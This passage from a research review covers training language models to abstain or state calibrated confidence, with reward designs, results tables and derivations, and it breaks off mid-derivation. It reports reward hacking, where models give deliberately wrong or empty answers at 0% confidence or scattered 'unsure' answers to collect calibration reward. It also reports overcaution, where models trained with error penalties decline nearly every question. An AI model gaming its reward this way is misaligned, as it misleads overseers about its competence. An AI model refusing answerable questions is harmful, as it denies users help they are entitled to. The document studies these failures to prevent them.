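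More elaborate rewards didn't help. In one variant, abstaining earned a full point on questions that the model had failed 256 times before training, and accuracy minus error rate on CRAG dropped from 37.2 to 32.7 points. Wei and colleagues suspect that a list of failed questions made before training goes out of date as the model learns. Training on the model's current output reduced errors. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs left the error rate at 43.7%, while refreshing the pairs after each round brought it down to 29.5% by the third round, though it rose again in the fourth. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that checked answers during training, Llama ended up declining almost everything.

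The method also worked on models of other sizes. The error rate on CRAG fell from 45.1% to 21.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 27.1% to 18.2% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. The larger model's error rate fell less, partly because it was lower to begin with.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with the same ternary reward on NaturalQuestions, without documents, and got a less favourable result. Llama's error rate fell from 55.3% to 11.5% and its accuracy from 38.7% to 34.9%, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it declined to answer 83.0% of the questions. The drop in errors therefore looks reliable, but the loss of correct answers varies a good deal with the model and the training data.

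### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether training was necessary. They told 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. On one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong number after writing in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply.

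GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was an exception. GPT-4o declined to answer 5% of these with no penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100. Kalai and colleagues' later tests, described in the previous section, also found that newer models abstain more as the stated penalty rises, though not enough. Some models therefore respond to penalties in the prompt, but a prompt alone has not produced the right amount of abstention.

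Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a separate model for each value of λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They began with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, got about 15% of the puzzles wrong with λ at 0 and under 2% with λ at 1. The λ = 1 model declined to answer about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, without difficulty labels.

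Higher penalties made training less stable. The λ = 10 model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80, but only 10% by step 300. The λ = 20 model ended up declining everything. A later section covers this failure, for which *Abstention as an Action* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

They repeated the experiment on hard competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B and on medical exam questions with Qwen3-1.7B:

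| λ | Threshold | Maths: accuracy | Maths: error rate | Medicine: coverage | Medicine: accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 11.4% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | – |

In mathematics, setting λ to 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one point. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. In medicine, the model could reach 87% accuracy only by declining 93% of the questions. The results differ partly because the medical model knew much less to begin with, and probably also because a model can check a calculation as it goes along but has little to check when it half-remembers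 a fact about a drug.

The medical experiment also tested prompting without the penalty training. When this model was told that the penalty for an error was 5 points instead of 1, its abstention rate fell from 6.6% to 5.9%, although a larger penalty should have made it abstain more often.

To measure over-abstention, Mohamadi and colleagues tested the λ = 0 model, which almost always answers, on the mathematics problems that each model usually declined. There were 154 such problems for the λ = 1 model, and 33.6% of the λ = 0 model's answers to them were correct, compared with 88.5% overall. For the λ = 10 model there were 878, and 75.2% of the λ = 0 model's answers were correct, so most of those abstentions lost a correct answer. Abstaining was still the right decision at λ = 10, because 75.2% is below the 91% threshold.

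No single model scored best under every error penalty. With no penalty, the λ = 0 model scored 0.89 points per mathematics problem and the λ = 10 model scored 0.64. With a penalty of 10 points per error, the λ = 10 model scored 0.39 and the λ = 0 model scored −0.20.

### Passing declined questions to another model

When one model abstains, Mohamadi and colleagues pass the question to a less cautious one. Their cascade starts with the λ = 10 model, then tries the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0, and it uses the first answer given.

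On the mathematics problems, the full chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Asking the λ = 0 model 16 times and taking the most common answer got 91.1% right, but used about ten times as many queries. The chain also got 10.0% wrong, nearly as many as the λ = 0 model alone, because that model answers whatever the others decline. Stopping the chain at λ = 1 gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The λ = 1 model got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so that model alone gave most of the benefit.

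Asking the same model again can also help, since it samples its replies at random and may find a solution on another attempt. Repeating a declined puzzle up to 64 times raised the λ = 1 model's accuracy on knights and knaves from 77.5% to 92.5%. The share it got wrong also rose, to about 7%. With repeated attempts, the threshold no longer means the same thing, because a model that declines 63 times and answers once is hardly confident.

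### How the same price affects different models

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the cost of an error at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained Granite-3.3-2B, from IBM, and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions. Each entry gives the percentages right, wrong and declined:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
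|---|---|---|---|
| No training, "I don't know" offered | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with a reward for abstaining, but a simpler explanation may be that the models differed in accuracy. Granite was right on about 47% of the questions when it had to answer them all. If it can't distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, its best policy at any threshold above 47% is to decline everything, and it declined almost everything. Qwen was right on 67.5%, so the same policy would be best for it only at thresholds above 67.5%. The two models also come from different companies, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to size.

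With a reward of 0, Qwen lost ten points of accuracy and made as many errors as before training. Only the reward of +0.3 clearly reduced errors, by 17 points, but accuracy also fell by 17 points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by as much as ten points.

On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained, because there were almost no abstentions for GRPO to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this version got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 39%. Its accuracy on the problems it attempted was 57%, whereas the version that never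 abstained got 66% of all the problems right. The random examples taught the model to write "I don't know", but they also seem to have made it worse at mathematics.

### Using the other answers in the group

GRPO already collects a group of replies to each question, and some researchers use them to adjust the reward. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that a fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1 treats all questions as equally difficult. They add $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts in the group that were right. This encourages abstention when most attempts failed and discourages it when most succeeded.

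The argument is not quite right, because a fixed threshold already leads to different decisions on easy and hard questions. The adjustment also leaves the threshold at 50%, where an abstention, which earns $1-2p$, and an answer, which earns $2p-1$, break even. It changes only how strongly the reward favors one choice over the other on either side of that threshold. The gains were small. The new method beat the ordinary ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets for abstention, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary reward. Each result comes from a single training run.

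Gao and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining. If any reply in the group is right, an abstention gets the same penalty as an error. If none is right, an abstention gets a full point. They combined this with a first training stage that puts less pressure on the model to abstain. Llama then got 42.7% of NaturalQuestions right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for the ternary reward. That is an improvement if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.5 times the credit for a correct answer. However, the rule often penalizes abstention even when the model is unlikely to be right. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right will produce at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight, and the rule will penalize any abstentions in those groups.

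An and Xu base the reward for expressing confidence on how often a model's answers agree. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", and a second model groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns a point if it is marked "sure" and belongs to a group of at least five, or if it is marked "unsure" and belongs to a smaller group. Correct answers earn a separate reward.

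This separate reward was essential. Without it, the model learned to hack the reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure", which easily earned the point for confidence. Even with the separate reward, the method does not directly penalize errors, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times still earns the point by saying "sure".

An and Xu trained Llama3-8B on fill-in-the-blank facts and tested it on other kinds of question. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the model answered 68.4% correctly before training. After training, it answered 61.7% correctly and marked those answers "sure", compared with 26.3% for a model trained with R-Tuning. On An and Xu's combined score for answering known questions and declining unknown ones, R-Tuning did better on the type of question used in training (79.0 to 74.3) but worse on TriviaQA (49.5 to 70.8). Agreement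 seems to carry over to new questions better than a fixed list of what the model got wrong.

### Who should choose λ?

λ compares the harm of an error with the benefit of a right answer, taking "I don't know" as the starting point. Suppose an office worker can look up a fact in five minutes. A right answer from the model saves five minutes, and a wrong one leads to 45 minutes of corrections. Then λ is 9, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If a colleague can fix a mistake in one minute, λ is 0.2 and an answer is worth having at 17%.

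A developer can't know how much harm an error would do to every user. The person or organization that would bear the harm should therefore choose λ, and the developer should supply a model that can follow that choice. Training with a fixed λ instead builds one trade-off into the model for everybody.

Mohamadi and colleagues put λ in the prompt during training to teach one model to handle every penalty. The model's abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models. A model trained with the average penalty did slightly better. An earlier attempt by another group found almost no response to λ.

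He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace that earlier failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with one abstention and three errors, the abstention's advantage is +1.73 if the penalty for an error is 1 point. If the penalty is 10 points, the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation are both ten times as large, so the advantage is still +1.73. The same cancellation happens in every group with only two different rewards. λ therefore affects the advantages only in groups that contain a right answer, an error and an abstention, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

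Without the division, the abstention's advantage is 0.75 in one case and 7.5 in the other, so the model can learn the difference. But the questions with the highest penalties dominate training and make it unstable. Mohamadi and colleagues had already left out the division, so this second problem may be why their model responded only weakly.

He and colleagues solve it by shrinking all three rewards together as training goes on. For a target of 90%, the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and an error start at 1, 0 and −9 and end at 0.1, 0 and −0.9. The threshold stays at 90% because multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which choice is better.

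This worked. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. The model's ability to answer was almost unaffected, since its accuracy when forced to answer was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after training with a binary reward. On competition mathematics, the model responded even to changes of one percentage point in the target.

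It did much worse on obscure facts. A version with 30 billion parameters got only 8.3% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified right when it had to answer. Its accuracy on attempted questions fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the target, so a user who asked for 90% reliability on such questions wouldn't get close to it.

Setting a very high penalty is no guarantee either. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 100 for medical diagnosis and λ = 1 for homework help, yet their own medical model declined almost everything at λ = 10. In practice, they recommend training or prompting the model at several values of λ, measuring its errors and abstentions on questions like those it will face, and picking the value whose results suit the use. A hospital or a law firm can do that with its own questions, but most individual users can't, so the developer still has to choose a default for them.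 Publishing that default would at least let users see how heavily the developer penalized wrong answers.

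## How can a model be trained to state a confidence that matches its accuracy?

If a model states its confidence, users can set their own threshold for relying on its answers. If it answers "1912, 80% confident", a user with a 50% threshold can use the answer, while one with a 90% threshold should ignore it. This only works if the model is calibrated, so several research groups have made the training reward depend on the stated confidence.

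### Why an honest number scores best

Let $q$ be the model's true chance of being right and $c$ the confidence it states. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when $c=q$.

The logarithmic score is $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, and higher is better. Its expected value is $q\ln c+(1-q)\ln(1-c)$, and the slope of that expression with respect to $c$ is

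$$\frac{q}{c}-\frac{1-q}{1-c}=\frac{q-c}{c(1-c)}$$

The slope is positive when $c$ is below $q$ and negative when $c$ is above $q$, so the maximum is again at $c=q$. Both scores are therefore proper scoring rules.

Some natural-looking scores don't reward a model for stating its actual chance of being right. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

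The two proper rules differ most in their penalties for confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100% confidence, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

### Why a score for confidence alone is not enough

A model rewarded only for its Brier score can get a perfect score of zero by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. If it instead gave an answer with a 60% chance of being right and honestly stated 60% confidence, its expected score would be worse, at 0.24. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) produced this failure in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a model they had already trained to answer questions and continued training it with the Brier score as its only reward. The model began to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its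 accuracy fell to zero.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the model states confidence $c$ and its answer has probability $q$ of being correct, the average reward is $q-(c-q)^2-q(1-q)$, which simplifies to $q^2-(c-q)^2$. For a calibrated model, $c=q$, so the average is $q^2$. This rises with $q$, so answers more likely to be correct earn more on average, and even an answer with a small chance of being correct earns more than a deliberately wrong one.

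Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic one breaks this. For a calibrated model with a 30% chance of being right, the expected total is

$$0.3+0.3\ln 0.3+0.7\ln 0.7\approx 0.30-0.36-0.25=-0.31$$

A deliberate error at 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. The table gives the expected reward for a calibrated model at other levels:

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
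|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, honest effort pays only when the model has at least a 65% chance of being right.

With the logarithmic version, a right answer stated at 10% confidence earns −1.30 and a wrong one earns −0.11, so the model loses more than a point by being right. A larger bonus for correctness only moves the problem to lower confidences, because $\ln c$ has no lower limit. Under RLCR's reward, a right answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one at the same confidence, so being right never lowers the reward. Damani and colleagues' proof requires a bounded scoring rule because the bonus must be at least as large as the largest amount by which a right answer's confidence score can fall below a wrong answer's at the same confidence,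 which is one point for the Brier score.

An experiment with an artificial task confirmed the prediction. The model saw up to five random draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and state 0% confidence. With the logarithmic reward, it did this almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With RLCR's reward, it kept guessing and got 34.4% right, with a calibration error of 2 points.

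### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering a question requires two of these paragraphs. A third of the questions included both, a third included one and a third included neither, so the model couldn't answer many of them reliably. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

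They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other benchmarks covering general knowledge, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. Besides accuracy and calibration error, they measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

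| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other six: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR was about one point less accurate than the model trained with a binary reward, but it had almost no calibration error. The binary-reward model stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so its confidence was useless for picking out errors.

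RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar benchmarks, but the remaining gap of 21 points is still too large for a user to trust a stated confidence of 80%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report another sign of it. At most one of several different answers to a question can be right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. The sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

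The results in mathematics were more mixed. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR matched the binary reward's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 26 points to 10. The separate classifier also reached 10 points and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on other subjects, and it needs only one model.

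Fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning reduced the error in mathematics to 8 points. However, accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model had often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

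Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from the written analysis. Damani and colleagues found that asking the model trained with a binary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 3 points to 9 and made its replies less than half as long.

Training with a ternary reward did not produce calibrated confidence either. A model that earned half a point for abstaining had a calibration error of 31 points when it was later told to answer every question. Such a reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being correct is above or below one threshold, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

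### Training the confidence without training the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score with no bonus for correctness. On its own, this reward would make deliberate errors the best policy. To prevent this, the method has the model write an answer first, which becomes a fixed part of the prompt. The model then adds a confidence from 0 to 10, and training adjusts only the probabilities of those last few tokens. Training doesn't encourage deliberate errors because the reward never reinforces the choice of answer. The method also clips the stated confidence, as a probability, to keep it slightly away from 0 and 1, so the penalty for a confident error is finite.

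Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA cut its calibration error from 34.6 points to 2.3 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards it used a much wider range.

A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, takes less compute than Rewarding Doubt. On familiar questions it did almost as well overall, and its calibration error was lower on all five models in the study. It did worse on new material. On medical exam questions, which neither method was trained on, the probe's error was 21 points and Rewarding Doubt's was 11, compared with 45 for the original model. On common-sense questions, Rewarding Doubt's error was 29 points, no better than the original model's 28, although its AUROC was higher.

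Damani and colleagues object that a model rewarded only for calibration may learn to give wrong answers on purpose. Their own tests suggest that this objection doesn't apply when training leaves the answer alone. When they applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell from 37 points to 8, compared with 3 for RLCR. This design can't improve the answers, so the developer has to train for accuracy separately.

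### One model for every threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to try to teach a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states, as in the attempts described in the previous section. They put a random threshold $t$ in the prompt for each training question. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with $t$, and the model declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. This fits He and colleagues' explanation that GRPO's division by the standard deviation often cancels the size of the penalty.

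They then took the user's threshold $t$ out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence $c$, and a program shows the answer only if $c \ge t$. The user can change $t$ without retraining the model or asking the question again.

To train for every threshold at once, Wu and colleagues average the ternary reward over all of them. They give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for an abstention, which makes $t$ the break-even point. A model that states $c$ answers whenever $t$ is below $c$ and abstains whenever it is above. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

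$$\text{right: } c+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=2c-c^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -c+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=-c^2$$

This is RLCR's reward, since $2c-c^2$ equals $1-(1-c)^2$. RLCR can therefore be read as training for a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If most users have thresholds near 0 or 100%, the same averaging gives a clipped logarithmic reward.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They compared it with larger models, including GPT-5, which they prompted for a confidence but did not train. They also tested a confidence estimate that needs no extra tokens. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and they used its final prediction as the confidence. The last two columns follow from the accuracies and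 gains they report:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Right answers per error, always answering | Right answers per error, averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 16 points | 0.71 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 29.1% | 63 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary reward | 36.1% | 56 | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier reward | 39.5% | 18 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
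| Qwen3-4B, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 6 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The main claim is that the small Qwen model estimates its own uncertainty better than GPT-5 does. Qwen does separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better, and abstaining more than doubles its ratio of right answers to errors, while GPT-5's rises by about a quarter. But GPT-5 still gives more right answers per error because it solves far more of the problems. The comparison also favours Qwen because it had been trained on mathematics with the same reward.

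To test whether the skill carries over to other subjects, Wu and colleagues gave the maths-trained model factual questions from SimpleQA. It answered only 5.8% correctly, but its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so it had learned something that applies outside mathematics. Because it got nearly every question wrong, an error of 46 points means it was still far too confident. Wu and colleagues describe the result as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini's error was similar, at 45 points, but Grok's was lower, at 31. GPT-5 did much better than all three, with an error of 10 points and an AUROC of 0.84. The critic's predictions transferred less well than the model's stated confidence, with an error of 67 points.

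### Confidence for each claim

A long answer is often partly right, and a single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to split its solution into steps and give each step a confidence and a short reason for any doubt. A user would see the full solution, with steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold highlighted rather than deleted, because deleting a step would make the rest hard to follow.

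The training data only shows whether the final answer is right, so the reward needs a single confidence for the whole solution, calculated from the confidences for its steps. Multiplying them lets the model overstate its confidence in each step. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be accurate for the whole solution even though several of the steps are much less reliable than 80%. If the reward uses the lowest confidence instead, the model has to mark some step at 11% to report the same overall confidence, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

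With GPT-5 judging each step, the lowest-number version had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the multiplication version and 0.62 before training. Its calibration error was still 26 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of only 13 points, but mainly because 89% of its steps were right. Its accuracy hardly varied with the confidence it stated, so its numbers would be a poor guide to which steps to check.

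### Which reward functions hold up?

Damani and colleagues had also tried the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, and there the model did not start making deliberate errors. Its accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%. They suggested that the problem may not arise on many datasets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that it does. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a range of rewards on four datasets. The table shows accuracy on some of them, including a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed:

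| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |

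Training with RLCR's reward kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone, as the theory predicts. With the full logarithmic score, the model stopped attempting all DeepMath questions and most HotpotQA-Modified questions, sometimes replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On the original HotpotQA, where every question comes with the paragraphs needed to answer it, accuracy fell by only one point. The model is therefore most likely to stop attempting answers when it would probably get many of the questions wrong. Model size may also matter, since Damani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model kept attempting answers after training on similar data.

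Doubling the Brier term shows that a bounded rule isn't automatically safe. A calibrated model's expected reward becomes $2q^2-q$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 50%. With the doubled term, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss such a loss on hard questions, particularly if training was also improving the easy answers.

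An unbounded reward can also avoid encouraging deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues designed a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. The penalty for a confident error has no limit, but a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. Adding a logarithmic score to a one-point reward for correctness works for nearly the same reason if the score is scaled to 0.19 of its size. A right answer then earns less than a wrong one only at confidences below about 0.5%, which hardly ever matter.

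However, a reward can train a model poorly even when the model has nothing to gain from deliberate errors. With the unbounded reward, for example, accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33.1%, about 20 points lower than with a reward for correctness alone.

Tan and colleagues also found that developers can choose which way a model errs. RLCR's reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but other rewards penalize one more than the other. In most of their tests, the models' average confidence shifted away from the error that was penalized more. A hospital, for example, might prefer a model that tends to understate its confidence.

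### When a model only ever states high confidence

All these rewards rely on the model trying out different levels of confidence during training. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon Web Services, examined a case where this doesn't happen. They didn't ask for a stated number. Instead, they took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, such as "B" or "unsafe", as its confidence. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples each of common-sense questions and content moderation. The results for the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, were typical:

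| Method | Common sense: accuracy | Calibration error | Moderation: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.5% | 30 points | 82.2% | 16 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 7 | 83.7% | 4 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 73.7% | 24 | 87.8% | 12 |
| GRPO with calibration term | 73.7% | 16 | 88.6% | 9 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, and reinforcement learning with GRPO gave better accuracy. However, the fine-tuned models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

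The reasoning caused the overconfidence. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each question, at least 94% of the final choices had a probability above 0.99, whether or not they were right. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning for a different option, taken from another question, the model switched its choice in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The last token only repeats the reasoning's conclusion, so its probability is a poor guide to whether that conclusion is true. GRPO therefore had no well-calibrated replies to reinforce. The calibration term in the table avoids this problem by directly pushing the option probabilities towards equality whenever the answer is wrong.

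These results qualify Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. In all twelve of Yaldiz and colleagues' comparisons, GRPO with a binary reward slightly reduced the calibration error, mainly because the models became more accurate while remaining just as confident. The same thing happened in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, where the error fell from 53 points to 37. In their experiments, calibration error rose only on the benchmarks they hadn't trained on, where accuracy barely changed.

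*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5% of the confidences stated by three untrained models were below 50%. If a model writes "30%" in one reply out of a thousand, training can change the probability of that number only very slightly, because the size of the change is proportional to how often the number appears. RLCR therefore tends to move a model's stated confidence between a few high values. The paper's RLCR model was 39% less accurate on one set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

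One proposal adds supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and calculates the share that are right. Each right answer gets a target confidence halfway between that share and 100%, and each wrong answer gets one halfway between that share and 0%. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. The training set includes equal numbers of examples for each target so that the model practises the whole range. The model learns the low confidence attached to wrong answers but doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

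Wang and colleagues compared the methods using Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on 16 benchmarks:

| Method | Maths: accuracy | Calibration error | General questions: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.3% | 34 points | 45.4% | 47 points |
| Binary reward | 64.2% | 32 | 43.9% | 52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14 | 44.0% | 31 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 17 | 43.7% | 24 |
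| RLCR after fine-tuning | 67.2% | 9 | 45.7% | 18 |
| Rewarding Doubt after fine-tuning | 67.6% | 14 | 45.6% | 19 |

Both original methods improved calibration without reducing accuracy in mathematics, so this test by another group supports their central claims. The calibration errors are much larger than the 2 or 3 points in the original papers' best results, and neither method is clearly better. The extra fine-tuning helped both methods and three others in the study.

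Other researchers are changing where the model reports its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward to confidence stated during the model's reasoning as well as after its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues against writing the confidence as text and instead reads it from a separate output of the network. Training can adjust that output directly, without waiting for the model to generate a different number.

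## Why can penalizing errors make a model refuse everything?

Some models trained with a penalty for errors stop answering even questions they would get right. Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 20 model, for example, ended up declining every logic puzzle. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting version, can fail to prevent this.

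### How the pull back towards answering disappears

Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability

$$\sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where $v$ is a number it computes from the question. The probability is 88% when $v$ is 2, 50% when $v$ is 0 and about 0.1% when $v$ is −7.

An answer with chance $q$ of being right earns $m=q-\lambda(1-q)$ on average, and an abstention earns 0, so the expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$. Adding a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and writing $v_0$ for the value of $v$ before training, the slope of the training objective with respect to $v$ is

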